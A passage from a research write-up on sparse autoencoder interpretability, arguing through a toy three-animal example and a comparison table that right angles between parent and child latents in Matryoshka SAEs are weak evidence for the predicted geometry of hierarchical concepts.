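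These results are evidence against the idea that larger dictionaries must lose general concepts, but the parent latents could still have gaps. The theory counts a feature as recovered when a latent's F1 score exceeds a threshold, and a parent latent that misses a tenth of its cases but never fires wrongly scores about 0.95. Embeddings of whole texts may also differ from the single-token hidden states on which researchers have measured most absorption.

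### Right angles by design

A dictionary with a parent latent at a right angle to its child latents would match the geometry Park and colleagues predict. Whether this match is evidence for that geometry depends on whether training would produce the right angles anyway.

Suppose every animal in the data is a mammal, a bird or a fish, all equally common. Each input is p + cᵢ, where p and the three child directions are perpendicular unit vectors and c̄ is the average of the child directions. With one parent latent and three child latents, three dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly:

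| Dictionary | Parent latent | Child latents | Cosine of parent and child latents | Cosine of two child latents | Error of an inner level with only the parent latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbing | p, never active | p + cᵢ | 0.71 | 0.5 | 2 |
| True directions | p | cᵢ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hedged | p + c̄ | cᵢ − c̄ | 0 | −0.5 | 0.67 |

As in the previous section, an ordinary SAE learns the first dictionary. A Matryoshka SAE with the parent latent as its inner level has the lowest loss with the third dictionary, not with the true directions. The child latents in that dictionary are differences from an average, so they are at right angles to the parent because of the same identity that produced right angles between averaged concept vectors. The child latents also point away from each other, as Costa and colleagues saw between siblings in their Matryoshka SAEs.

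The hedged dictionary is close to what Park and colleagues proposed, since an animal vector estimated as an average of animals is also p + c̄. The two differ when some animals are more common than others, because the inner latent gives more weight to the common ones, while an average over a list of words counts each word once.

A right angle between a Matryoshka SAE's parent and child latents is therefore weak evidence about the model. The same goes for matching pursuit, because the algorithm favours small overlaps among latents that fire together. The design of Muchane and colleagues gives better evidence, because a child's vector doesn't have to be perpendicular to its parent's and could repeat or cancel part of it. Even there, the parent has to reconstruct the input partly on its own, which pushes it towards an average of its cases.

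Tests on ordinary SAEs avoid this problem, but the evidence so far is only about whole families of concepts. When Zhang and colleagues intervened on SAEs for Pythia-160m, the children's directions had effects comparable to the parent's. The researchers therefore claim a causal role only for the subspace that a WordNet family spans. This result is consistent with the parent direction being orthogonal to the child–parent differences, but also with many other arrangements within the subspace.

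Park and colleagues' prediction is about whitened vectors in the last layer, but the Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma-2-2B were trained on layer 12 and Muchane and colleagues' SAEs on layer 20, both with ordinary Euclidean distance. A cosine of 0 or 0.3 between a parent latent and a child latent in those layers therefore wouldn't confirm or refute the prediction.
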